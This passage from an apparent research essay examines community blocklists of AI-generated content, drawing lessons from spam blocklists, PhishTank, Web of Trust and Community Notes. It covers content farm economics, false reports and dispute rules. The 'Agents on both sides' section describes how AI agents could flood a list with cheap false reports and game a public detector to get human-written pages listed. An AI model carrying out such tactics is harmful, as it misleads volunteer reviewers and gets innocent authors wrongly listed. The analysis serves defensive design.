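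AI publishers already take over old domains for other reasons. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a network uncovered by DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising for fraud. The network's operators exploited the history and traffic of existing domains, and one of their sites was tied to a financial blogger who had died. Press Gazette's *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* mentions dormant news sites that AI publishers have taken over. If a maintainer had exempted one of these sites as human-written before the takeover, the new owner would inherit the exemption. Maintainers could reduce this risk with software that withdraws an exemption whenever the domain's registration lapses or changes hands.

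Some websites protect their ads by making the page break when the ads are blocked, so that the ad blocker seems to be at fault. Alrizah and colleagues found sites that had tied ads to legitimate content, so that an ad blocker removed both. AdGuard's *Websites crash, blame ad blockers* describes the case of FlatpanelsHD, a television review site. The page loaded more or less normally, then turned into a jumble of text a few seconds later, with a message blaming the ad blocker's faulty rules. AdGuard traced the damage to a script that removes the page's styling when it detects blocked ads, and found the same behaviour on dozens of sites. It also reports that the Russian portal Mail.ru hid its news section from people with ad blockers, then emailed them to say that the blockers had removed it. AdGuard has an obvious interest in blaming the sites, but it quotes the code.

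Some websites deliberately make their pages break when ads are blocked, which takes advantage of list editors' concern about false positives. A reader who sees a broken page may switch off the ad blocker, which brings the ads back, or complain to the editors, who may repair the page by adding an exception that lets the ads through. Some of the complaints about wrongly blocked content on EasyList's forum are therefore about damage the website caused on purpose, though nobody seems to have counted them.

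Publishers that mix machine-generated and human-written pages on one domain get similar protection, even if they don't intend it, because subscribers will complain if a maintainer lists the whole site.

### What listings did to spammers' income

The best evidence about money comes from the sales databases of SpamIt and GlavMed, two programmes that sold counterfeit medicines online. The databases leaked after a conflict. The programmes handled payment and delivery and paid a commission to affiliates who brought in customers. SpamIt's affiliates worked almost entirely by email, while GlavMed's mostly manipulated search results.

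In *Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (2014), Chachra, McCoy and colleagues compared when each sale occurred with when URIBL, an email blocklist of web domains, listed the shop's domain. They judged the list by four attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | Result for SpamIt's domains |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon a domain gets onto the list | Mostly within 48 hours; listed domains earned $21 each before that |
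| Coverage | How many of the domains the list includes | 88% of about 40,000; the other 12% earned about $1,900 each, or 62% of all revenue |
| Penalty | What a listing does to a domain | Mail went to junk folders; listed domains earned another $147 each |
| Cost imposed | What the spammer pays for a replacement | $0.10 to $10 a domain, and software could do the replacing |

URIBL listed domains quickly, but the penalty was weak. Listed domains made 87 per cent of their money after the listing, because mail filters usually just classed their messages as spam. Customers wanted the medicines and went looking for them. About 20 per cent of the sales through Hotmail and 40 per cent of those through Yahoo Mail came from people who had opened the message in their junk folder.

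If software had blocked all access to each domain once it was listed, the domain would have earned only the initial $21. Whether that would have ruined the business depends on the price of a domain. An affiliate who kept 40 per cent of sales would receive $8.40 per domain. That would be a loss if the domain cost $10, but a profit if it cost 10 cents, before the cost of sending the spam.

The domains that URIBL missed were much more lucrative, probably not by coincidence. Of the listed domains, 96 per cent had appeared in mail to spam traps, compared with 0.5 per cent of the unlisted ones. Some spammers evidently managed to mail only real people, so their domains never reached the traps. But a quarter of the unlisted domains appeared in messages that people had identified as spam. This is encouraging for volunteers who list AI content, because they have no traps and rely on people's reports.

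Mixed domains were a problem here as well. Many spam messages linked to an intermediate page that redirected the customer to the shop. For SpamIt, 86 per cent of the revenue from such links came through free hosting services, which cost the spammers nothing and often did not appear on blocklists. Maintainers were presumably reluctant to list services that also hosted thousands of innocent pages.

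The comparison covers only part of the trade. The per-domain averages imply that the SpamIt domains in it earned about $15 million, while Chachra and colleagues put the two programmes' total sales at $170 million over three years. *Understanding URL Abuse for Profit*, a dissertation on two such programmes, gives a lower total of $41 million for the same length of time.

The dissertation concludes that a listing limits the income from a web address but does not undermine overall profitability. Affiliates replaced their listed domains. Neither account documents a seller who gave up because of a blocklist. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues argue that spam persists because it is profitable, and that lists of web addresses affect only one part of the business.

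Making new domains harder to get might achieve more than listing them faster. Kreibich, Grier and Hollenbeck (2013) look for warning signs when someone registers a domain, because methods that depend on seeing the spam may work only after the spammer has profited. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* reports that checks at registration reduce abuse without deterring legitimate customers. Volunteers who maintain blocklists can't add these checks themselves, because the companies that sell domains control registration.

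### Why administrators closed their mail relays

In the 1990s most mail servers were open relays, which forward messages for anyone. Administrators left them open so that mail would still get through if a user's own server failed. According to Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013), this became a problem around 1997, when a company called Cyber Promotions found that other networks were blocking its servers and began sending its advertisements through other people's open relays.

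Several groups then set up DNSBLs of open relays. Once a relay was on a list, subscribers rejected everything it sent, including its owner's ordinary mail. The administrator found out from the rejections, upgraded or reconfigured the server, and asked the list's maintainer to remove it.

*Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports tests by the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, which repeatedly took random samples of 500 mail servers and tried to send a message through each one. In January 1998, 51.8 per cent of the servers delivered it. The share fell to 36.4 per cent that July, 17.6 per cent in July 1999 and 6.4 per cent in January 2001. In August 2002, only two of the 500 servers delivered the message.

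Changes in mail software also helped close open relays. Sendmail, a widely used mail server program, relayed mail for everyone by default until version 8.9, according to O'Reilly's *Relaying*. The new default was in place by February 1999, when Nemeth (1999), in *Sendmail and anti-spam*, mentioned it to a programmer whose operating system still came with the older, "wide open" version. An administrator who installed the new version would have closed the relay even without having heard of blocklists.

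The two causes also reinforced each other. A new default had no effect on a server until its administrator upgraded, and being listed gave the administrator an urgent reason to upgrade. Separating the two effects would require comparing how quickly listed and unlisted relays closed, and nobody appears to have done this. Even Spamhaus credits both the lists and the software developers. The lists probably sped up a change that better software would eventually have brought about.

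The survey probably overstates how quickly the change happened across the internet. Hoffman drew the servers from the addresses of people on the consortium's mailing lists, who were presumably better informed about mail than most. Spamhaus says that the number of active open relays kept growing through 2001, levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002, and then declined. Both accounts can be true because the internet was growing quickly, so the number of open relays could rise even as their share of all servers fell.

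Their size protected some owners of listed mail servers in ways that a small firm probably couldn't have expected. According to class notes from the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, ORBS, a list of open relays, included MIT, whose network manager couldn't fix the problem because the campus had so many computers. Some companies that used ORBS made an exception for MIT, and others stopped using the list when they found MIT on it.

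Spam did not fall as the relays closed. Hoffman notes that the amount a typical user received rose significantly between the last two surveys, and concludes that the amount of spam is unrelated to the number of open relays. This goes too far, since spam might have risen even faster if the relays had stayed open. But spammers clearly had alternatives. In *News Article*, part of a discussion among anti-spam researchers, Shafranovich (2003) asked where spam now came from. Another participant, Steve Atkins, reported that a lot came from ordinary servers and from open proxies, which pass on other kinds of internet traffic, and less from open relays. Spamhaus says spammers moved to proxies and virus-infected computers during 2003.

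The improvement didn't entirely last, either. Most of the specialised relay lists shut down after the mid-2000s, and in 2012 and 2013 Spamhaus had to list about 4,000 open relays. Many were open because security equipment was badly configured, and some because administrators believed spammers no longer looked for relays.

Listing worked on the relay owners because they were not spammers and had legitimate mail to lose. The repair was also easy, and anyone could test whether it had succeeded. Stock photo libraries and newspapers that carry some AI-generated material similarly have an audience to lose, and they could label that material or move it to a separate subdomain so that maintainers can list only that material. There is little evidence so far that blocklists have made them do so. Spotify announced its badges for AI personas after volunteers had begun listing AI artists, but the order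 of events doesn't show that the lists influenced the company.

An AI content farm is more like the spammer. It has nothing legitimate to protect, and to comply it would have to stop publishing the content that earns it money.

### Google's experiment with user blocks

In February 2011 Google released Personal Blocklist, a Chrome extension that let people remove a domain from their own search results (Cutts, 2011). The extension also sent each block to Google, which might use the information in its ranking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google Chrome's Personal Blocklist can remove sites from Google search results* (2011). Google was worried about content farms, which at that time paid people to write shallow articles.

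About a week later, Google changed its ranking to demote low-quality sites, which noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches. Google stated in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that it had not used the blocks to make this change, but had compared the two afterwards and found that the change addressed 84 per cent of the "top several dozen or so most-blocked domains".

The 84 per cent overlap is good evidence that ordinary users and Google's software agreed about the worst sites. But the ranking change must have demoted far more than a few dozen sites, and the figure doesn't show how many of the others users would also have wanted to block. A site demoted by mistake would not lower the figure.

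In March Google added a block option to the results page, so people no longer needed the extension. In April Singhal (2011) announced, in *High-quality sites algorithm goes global, incorporates user feedback*, that Google was beginning to use data about blocked sites in "some high-confidence situations". This and other new signals together affected about 2 per cent of US searches. Once blocks influence everyone's results, a site's competitors have a reason to submit false ones.

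Singhal advised the owners of demoted sites to evaluate and improve the quality of their sites. Google would make no manual exceptions, but rankings would update as sites changed. Relay owners faced similar pressure, but they could run a test to find the fault, while publishers had to guess why Google's software had demoted their sites.

The block option stopped working around January 2012, and Google officially dropped it in March 2013, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google kills blocked sites search feature* (2013). Search Engine Land's *Google Finally Discontinues The Blocked Sites Feature* notes that Google had promised two months earlier to bring it back. Google gave no reason for dropping it, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discontinues Blocked Sites After Months Of It Not Working* (2013) raises the possibility that too few people had used it. Google referred people back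 to the Chrome extension, which AlternativeTo's *Personal Blocklist* now lists as discontinued too.

A content farm loses one reader when someone blocks it personally, but it can lose most of the visitors it gets from search when a search engine lowers its ranking.

### What a listing costs an AI content farm

The costs of the network that Axios described are unusually well documented because its operators left their prompts and settings exposed in the sites' code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, call the network AutoBait. It had more than 200 sites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs, with slide shows of up to 56 slides. The operators paid about 4 cents a slide, or less than $2.25 a page, and each slide could carry eight advertisements. They had instructed the software to make pictures that don't look AI-generated.

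Advertisers paid an average of $1.21 per thousand automatically placed ads in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money*. If a visitor sees 80 ads across ten slides and the site keeps half of what the advertisers pay, the visit earns the site about 4.8 cents. At that rate, a page recovers its cost after 47 visits, and a $10 domain after 207.

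These numbers are rough because some ad spaces go unsold and others refresh every few seconds, but they fit another estimate from DoubleVerify. Digiday's *AI 'girlfriend ads' are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that a different group of networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. At 4.8 cents a visit, the group would earn about $1.2 million a year, enough for several networks to earn that much each.

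Suppose an operator buys a $10 domain, fills it with 50 new pages for $112.50, and gets 1,000 visits a day. The site earns about $48 a day and recovers its costs in less than three days. If a volunteer lists it after a week, the operator has already made a profit of more than $200. The income lost after that depends on how many of the site's visitors subscribe to the list.

| Share of visits from subscribers | Revenue lost per day | Time until the loss equals a $10 domain |
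|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05 | About 7 months |
| 1% | $0.48 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | $4.84 | 2 days |
| 90% | $43.56 | Less than 6 hours |

A site can ignore a list that only 1 per cent of its visitors use, and most community lists of AI content probably reach a smaller share. The table also overstates the loss by valuing subscribers the same as other visitors. Many subscribers use the lists in uBlock Origin, which also blocks ads, so the site was already earning little or nothing from their visits.

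Only a dominant search engine or news feed could bring the figure to 90 per cent, and at that level the operator has to move at once. Copying the pages costs almost nothing, and a new domain costs $10. The operator mainly loses the old domain's standing with search engines and its regular traffic, which is probably why operators take over domains that already have a history. The price of such a domain may matter more than the price of the text, but none of these accounts gives that price.

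A list that filters search results cannot cut off every source of income. According to Waugh, many of the French operators make money by linking to other sites to raise those sites' search rankings, which requires no human readers. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes other AI news sites that persuade visitors to accept browser notifications, then use the notifications to bring them back. These visitors return without seeing a search result that an extension could remove.

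Advertisers could do more damage to a listed site than readers could. If companies that buy half of a site's ads refused to appear on listed domains, the site could lose up to half its income from every visitor, including people who have never heard of the list. DoubleVerify sells advertisers a service of this kind, so it has a commercial reason to describe the problem as serious, but a free list could have the same effect on income. Manach says that Google's advertising service places the ads on the French sites, so Google could cut off their income without changing its search results.

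Lists of channels and musicians may also harm those listed more than lists of websites do. A website's operator can replace a domain in minutes, but an AI-generated act with 100,000 monthly listeners has to rebuild its audience under a new name. A listing is therefore a stronger deterrent if a large streaming service or enough listeners apply it, but a mistaken listing also does more harm to a human musician.

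## Can false or coordinated reports corrupt a list?

A listing can deprive a website of most of its visitors from search, so competitors can benefit from a false one. List poisoning means using false reports to get legitimate sources listed or bad ones cleared. People have similarly used false copyright notices to get articles removed from Google. No comparable campaign against a list of AI content seems to have been reported, but most of those lists have so few subscribers that there is little reason to corrupt them.

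### Who files bad reports

Kagi's customers argued about this on the company's feedback forum. One user proposed having volunteers review new reports and using reputation points to give more weight to people whose earlier reports had been accurate. Another defended review by Kagi's staff, saying a community system would be abused by trolls, campaigners who report pages they disagree with, and marketers who push down competing results. This user had seen marketers do so on a local property advertising site, and added that other people would be confused or click the wrong button.

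This user cited Campbell's law, the observation that people start to game a measure once decisions depend on it. If volunteers earned points for reviewing, some would review blindly to collect them. The user still thought a reporter's record could help when reviewers are unsure about the content itself. They also thought Kagi was fairly safe for now, because it has few users and they pay, but that the risk would rise if it grew or cut its prices.

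Most bad reports are probably honest mistakes. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied PhishTank, a public list of sites that imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Anyone can submit an address, and registered users vote on it. Voters rejected 3 per cent of submissions, most of which seemed to come from people who misunderstood phishing and reported ordinary spam or other kinds of fraud.

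Moore and Clayton also describe two kinds of deliberate attacker. Selfish attackers only want to keep their own sites off the list, while undermining attackers want to discredit it by getting well-known legitimate sites listed. The operator of an AI content farm could have either aim. Getting a national newspaper listed might help the operator more than clearing one of their own domains, because subscribers who lose pages they want will drop the whole list.

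### Fake originals and invented companies

Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes how someone tried to remove from Google one of the British think tank's articles, which criticised a public relations firm. Somebody copied the article onto another website, and a company that the think tank could not trace then sent Google a copyright notice claiming that the original was the copy. A different company sent a second notice in nearly the same words, citing another copy whose web address contained a date 19 days before the original came out.

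Both notices used the odd phrase "completely infringing". Tax Policy Associates searched for it in Lumen, a database of takedown notices, and found 180 notices from senders with "Media Corporation" in their names. The targets included news reports about a solicitor's disciplinary case, allegations of sexual misconduct and pages of court records. Tax Policy Associates does not know who sent the notices.

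Tax Policy Associates got its article back by filing a counter-notice. Filing one is manageable, but the senders could generate notices automatically, while each victim had to answer by hand. Google replied that it uses automated and human review, looks for backdated copies and tracks networks of abuse. The think tank was not convinced, because Google had accepted notices in which several companies claimed to own the same article.

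The trick would also work against some blocklists. popcar lists sites that republish other people's articles, and a backdated copy could make the original look like the copy. A maintainer can guard against this by checking when each page first appeared in an independent web archive. It also helps to publish reports as well as decisions, because each of the 180 notices looked plausible alone and the pattern became obvious only when an outsider could search them all together.

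### The demand to block archive.today

In autumn 2025 a French group called the Web Abuse Association Defense told AdGuard to make its DNS service block archive.today, a site where people save copies of web pages. The service refuses to look up listed domains, so its users can't reach any part of those sites. The group alleged that archive.today's administrator had refused since 2023 to remove illegal material, and it followed up with what AdGuard regarded as direct threats. AdGuard's lawyers warned that French law might require the company to comply, at least for users in France.

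In *Behind the complaints*, AdGuard reports that it asked archive.today about the pages in question. The site answered within hours that it would remove the material and had never heard of these addresses before. AdGuard confirmed the removal, then looked into the group and found that its founders had registered it only in early 2025, through a process that can apparently be completed online without proof of identity. The official records the group had sent as evidence dated from August 2025, not 2023. Archive.today also supplied a similar complaint whose sender appeared to have impersonated a real lawyer.

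AdGuard concluded that the complaints were extremely suspicious and said it would go to the French police. Under the law the group had invoked, knowingly making a false report of this kind carries a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The group has disputed AdGuard's account.

However, the reported addresses did contain illegal material, and removing it was right whatever the group's motives were. But the group's demand that AdGuard block an entire archive over a few pages was too broad. A suspicious complaint also does not prove that its target is innocent. Tom's Hardware later covered allegations that archive.today had directed a flood of traffic at a security blogger's site to knock it offline.

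AdGuard took legal advice, wrote to the accused site, looked up the complainant's registration and compared timestamps. A volunteer with 15 minutes for each site can't do all of that, and the complaint probably took less time to write than to investigate.

Pressure can also get a source removed from a list. IBTimes' *Ad blocking 'under attack' after DMCA notice used to unfilter website domain* reports that the company Admiral used a copyright notice to have one of its domains taken off EasyList. Admiral argued that the domain was part of a system controlling access to copyrighted content. A maintainer who receives such a notice has to weigh the legal risk as well as the entry's accuracy, and an unpaid volunteer may well decide based on the legal risk.

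### Letting the crowd vote

If reviewers cannot investigate every report, they could ask many people to vote on each one and hope that honest voters outnumber the rest. Between February and September 2007, 3,798 PhishTank participants cast 881,511 votes, but 25 moderators cast 74 per cent of them. Anyone who corrupted or impersonated a few of those moderators could have had far more influence than the size of the crowd suggests.

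Voting was also slow. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with the private list of a company whose employees checked sites themselves. On average, PhishTank received ordinary phishing sites 11 minutes before the company did, but its voters confirmed them about 16 hours after the company had. The company took an average of eight seconds to confirm a site, presumably because the same employee often submitted and confirmed it in one step.

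Some of the delay came from wasted work. One gang put a different web address in each email, all leading to the same few domains, and PhishTank asked its users to vote on every address separately. More than 60 per cent of all votes were for this gang's domains. Maintainers of AI lists could avoid this by grouping reports by domain, or by operator if they know who it is.

PhishTank's voters were usually right. Moore and Clayton found only 42 decisions that PhishTank later reversed, though they may have missed some because PhishTank kept no public record of reversals. In 39 of these, voters had wrongly classed a legitimate site as phishing, including eBay's main site and the sites of several banks. Twelve of the 42 decisions had been unanimous, so agreement among voters did not guarantee accuracy.

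Inexperienced people made far more mistakes. Voters rejected 44 per cent of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2 per cent from the most active submitters. People who often voted with the minority also voted on the same addresses as each other almost 90 times as often as chance would predict. This could have been collusion, but Moore and Clayton think it more likely that the same confusing sites misled them. If so, a maintainer who bans people for voting alike would mostly ban honest people.

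The other obvious rules have similar problems. A limit on votes per person would have restricted the moderators, who cast most of the votes, and an attacker could get around it by registering more accounts. Banning everyone whose submissions were more than 5 per cent invalid would have excluded 44 per cent of submitters and lost 8,433 genuine phishing sites. The submitter with the most invalid reports (578) had also contributed the most sites.

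### Giving weight to a good record

A list can instead give more weight to some people's reports than to others'. PhishTank told Moore and Clayton that it weighted votes by each voter's accuracy over time. But 97 per cent of its submissions were genuine phishing sites, so someone who always voted "phishing" would have been right almost every time. That person could have built an excellent record without looking at the sites, then used it to get a legitimate site listed.

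Moore and Clayton conclude that the right answer should be hard to guess. Reviewers for an AI list therefore need a good number of human-written pages in their queue. If readers' reports don't supply enough, the maintainer can add the old test articles suggested earlier for measuring volunteers' error rates. These would also catch anyone who approves everything.

The largest experiment with weighted ratings was Web of Trust, a browser extension that puts a coloured symbol next to links to show how much other users trust a site. Chia and Knapskog (2011) found in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security* that the extension identified more bad domains than three automated services. Its users also reported scams, illegal pharmacies and misuse of personal information, which the automated services did not evaluate. Participation was as uneven as on PhishTank, but Web of Trust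 had several safeguards against abuse.

Web of Trust used a formula to decide whose ratings counted. Its developer told a critic on Mozilla's *Anmeldelser af Web of Trust, MyWOT/WOT* (a page of user reviews in Danish) that only "trustworthy users" could influence a site's rating. The company kept the formula secret, which made it harder to manipulate. But the owner of a badly rated site then had to trust the company that the raters deserved their influence.

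People had downloaded the Web of Trust extension well over 100 million times by July 2014, but *LookAhead* (Bhattacharya, Huhta and Asokan, 2015) found no trustworthiness rating for 58 per cent of the million most popular pages that month. New sites could wait days or months for a rating. If a list discounts reports from users without an established record, obscure sites will wait even longer, and an attacker with a few trusted accounts will meet little opposition when rating those sites.

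### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, handles organised voting differently. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (1, 0.5 or 0). A note needs support from people who normally disagree with each other before everyone can see it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that the system fits to all the ratings at once:

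predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers each person's viewpoint from who has agreed with whom, and gives people on opposite sides viewpoints with opposite signs. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating regardless of the note's quality. This increase doesn't count toward the note's helpfulness, which is a separate term. Under the basic rule, the system displays a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

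Suppose the overall mean is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1. Note A gets 50 "helpful" votes, all from the +1 side. Note B gets 40 "helpful" votes, 20 from each side. Each vote is a rating of 1, so for both notes the formula has to account for a difference of 0.6 from the mean.

- For note B, helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.6 for one side, and helpfulness minus viewpoint must also come to 0.6 for the other. The only solution is a helpfulness of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0, so the system displays the note.
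- For note A, only the +1 side has voted, so any helpfulness and viewpoint that add up to 0.6 fit the votes. The system settles this with a penalty on large values, which is heavier for helpfulness. If it is five times as heavy, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.1 and a viewpoint of 0.5, and the note stays hidden.

Note A loses although it has ten more votes. With these numbers, it would get the same scores if 20 people from the other side had also voted and all rated it "not helpful". In effect, the system counts people who have not voted as objectors. Another 500 votes from the +1 side would not change the result, so recruiting more supporters from one side does not help.

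### How well it resists manipulation

An attacker can still try to look like somebody from the other camp, or from neither. The system treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes, and according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026), apparently neutral raters have the most effect on a note's helpfulness score. The formula also gives careless or dishonest raters as much influence as careful ones, after adjusting for viewpoint.

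Truong and colleagues ran the real Community Notes software on simulated raters. When 5 to 20 per cent of the raters were bad, they could suppress particular notes that deserved to appear. When about 12 per cent consistently marked down good notes, the system displayed none of them. Its filter for unreliable raters failed because it compares each person with a consensus that the bad raters had already shifted. Twelve per cent of X's raters would be a very large conspiracy, but on a list with 50 active reviewers it would be six people.

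Goyal and colleagues propose changing the formula to give more influence to reliable raters, meaning people whose ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, track the note quality that the system estimates from everyone's ratings. On 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard version on widely seen notes. It was also much more resistant to coordinated false ratings that the researchers added to the data. But it has no independent measure of the truth, so if most raters share a mistake, it gives them more influence.

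Agreement between opposed groups removes partisan bias but leaves errors that both groups share, which is a problem for AI lists. People who love AI and people who hate it may both mistake a human author's writing for a chatbot's. A blocklist may also lack opposed groups, since most people who volunteer to report AI content presumably dislike it.

### Speed and coverage

Community Notes makes few mistakes in the notes it displays. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. The drawback is that most notes never appear, and those that do are often late. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3 per cent of notes reached the public between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. According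 to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have typically become visible after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened. Columbia Journalism Review found one that appeared 12 days after a misleading post about vaccines.

A displayed note can be withdrawn as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to July 2024. The system displayed 10 per cent of them and later withdrew 30.2 per cent of those displayed. Some of these reversals were no doubt corrections, but *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) links instability to a small group of extremely active raters, much like PhishTank's moderators.

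The delay would matter less for a list of websites. If a content farm's traffic halves every week, as in the earlier example, a 26-hour wait lets through only about a tenth of the visits that an immediate listing could prevent. One decision can also cover thousands of pages, while every misleading post needs its own note. The low coverage would be harder to accept, because many readers would conclude that a list of AI sites didn't work if it acted on only 8 per cent of its reports.

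### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the company's own program wrote 52 per cent of the notes displayed in June 2026. It wrote 41 per cent of the proposed notes, but these received only 22 per cent of the ratings. The program predicts whether people will find a note helpful before submitting it, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three.

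The volunteers' time has not kept pace with the number of notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 59 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. Total ratings therefore rose by only about 3 per cent.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own note-writing program from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with human-written ones on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, but X displayed 13 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes. The AI notes collected fewer ratings. They also tended to arrive later, because X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it.

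The AI program was clearly better on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that it does best where authoritative sources can settle a claim. There is often no such source to settle whether a machine made a particular picture or article. The success of AI on Community Notes is therefore weaker evidence that it could review reports for a slop list.

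### Vouching for newcomers

Open-source maintainers already receive plausible reports that nobody has checked. *Death by a thousand slops*, a 2025 post on a developer's blog, lists 21 bogus security reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. A commenter on the post proposed paying rewards only to people with a good record. Newcomers who had found a real flaw could ask an established member to vouch for them, though the commenter expected members to refuse total strangers. Vouch, a 2026 project for open-source contributions, is based on the same idea.

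Vouching would make new accounts on a blocklist much harder to get, because an attacker would have to win somebody's trust for each one. But one careless member could undo this. If that member vouches for five accounts the attacker controls, and each of those vouches for five more, the attacker has 30 accounts. A maintainer could limit the damage by counting all reports from accounts that trace back to the same member as one report, and by withdrawing a member's right to vouch if the newcomers they vouched for file false reports.

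Vouching also shuts out honest strangers, and lists such as EasyList depend on them to find mistakes. The owner of a wrongly listed site is unlikely to know any of the volunteers. A sensible compromise would require vouching for accusations but let anybody report a false positive. People could still try to get bad sites cleared, but a maintainer can look more carefully at a request from a site's owner.

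### What an attack costs

Suppose a list adds any site that five accounts report, with no further review. If accounts are free, an attack takes a few minutes. If each account costs $10 a month, five cost $50 a month, but the attacker can use them against any number of sites until somebody closes the accounts.

| Sites attacked in a month | Free accounts | $10 accounts that stay open | $10 accounts closed after one false report |
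|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| 100 | $0 | $50 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | $50 | $50,000 |

The fee therefore does little unless the maintainer also detects false reports and closes the accounts. Even then, $50 is cheap for a single target. If removing a competitor brings the attacker's site 100 more visits a day, at the 4.8 cents a visit estimated earlier, the attack pays for itself in less than 11 days. A company that sells something expensive could recover the money with one extra customer. *Tranco* (2018), a study of how people manipulate rankings of popular websites, similarly concludes that higher costs can deter large-scale manipulation but may not stop small cases.

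Human review does more than the fee to deter false reports. At Kagi, extra reports only make the review happen sooner, so using five accounts gives an attacker little advantage over using one. If one false report in 20 fooled the reviewer, and Kagi closed the account after each failure, an attacker would spend about $200 in fees for each success. The attacker would also have to make each report convincing, which until recently took a person's time.

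### Agents on both sides

AI agents can now write convincing reports at almost no cost. An agent can read a site, pick out its clumsiest sentences, and carefully explain why they look machine-generated. A thousand such reports could all be worded differently, with no shared phrase like "completely infringing" to show that they were coordinated.

A flood of reports can also do harm without getting any innocent site listed. Suppose the five volunteers from earlier, who can check 20 sites a day, receive 20 reports a day from honest readers and choose which reports to check at random. The last column assumes an AI filter that discards 95 per cent of the false reports and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

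| False reports per day | Honest reports checked, no filter | Honest reports checked, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 200 | 2 | 13 |
| 2,000 | Fewer than 1 | 3 |
| 20,000 | Almost none | Fewer than 1 |

The filter helps a great deal against 200 false reports, but the attacker can cancel its effect by sending about 20 times as many, which is easy if the agents cost almost nothing to run. AI review therefore needs a limit on how many reports each account can file. With a limit of five a day, filing 2,000 reports in a day would take 400 accounts. Those accounts would cost $4,000 a month at $10 each, or nothing if accounts are free.

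Community Notes limits how many notes AI writers can submit. A new AI writer must pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes before its notes reach human raters. After that, its daily allowance depends on its score, which is the number of notes raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by the total. A score of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. Of 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published a note for rating. A blocklist could limit reports in the same way, so that an agent filing false reports would soon lose its allowance, while a useful one could file hundreds.

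A patient attacker could first earn a large allowance by reporting real slop, which is plentiful, and then submit false reports. The accurate reports would at least improve the list. The maintainer can reduce the later damage by giving even trusted reporters little influence over well-established sites, where a false listing does the most harm.

Attackers can also exploit an AI reviewer with a low average error rate by reporting only the pages it is likely to misjudge. Suppose a reviewer relies on a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written pages, and anybody can download the same detector. An attacker could run it on 1,000 human-written pages from competing sites and report only the ten or so that it flags. The reviewer's detector would then confirm every one of these false reports.

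A second detector that outsiders can't test would catch some of these cases, but both detectors may be wrong about the same authors. Comparing the work with what the author wrote before ChatGPT, as described earlier, is safer.

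## What happens when someone disputes a listing?

On some blocklists, anyone can remove an entry within the hour. Other maintainers want an explanation of how the owner fixed the problem, or a fee. Email maintainers can be lenient because an address that starts spamming again soon turns up in their spam traps. Maintainers of AI lists have no equivalent, and a wrongly listed author has very little evidence to show them.

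### The nearest thing to a standard

The guidelines by Lewis and Sergeant, published as RFC 6471, are advice that nobody enforces, but the research group that worked on spam agreed on them. On disputes, they ask maintainers to:

- let entries expire unless the reason for listing still exists, and periodically review the ones that people added by hand
- offer a private way to request removal, and make sure their own list doesn't block the requests
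- reply within two days if possible, and within seven at the latest
- remove an entry once its owner meets the published conditions, without inventing new ones
- never charge for removal or for faster handling
- keep a record of why each entry is there, preferably in public.

A list that depends on manual removals should also have several administrators, so that nobody stays blocked because one person is on holiday. Several of the AI lists described earlier have a single maintainer.

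Lewis and Sergeant also favour "no questions asked" removal for many lists. The maintainer removes an entry as soon as anyone asks, and relists the address if the abuse resumes. They argue that a few missing entries hardly weaken a list, while quick removal corrects mistakes and stops small disputes from growing.

### Removal by anyone

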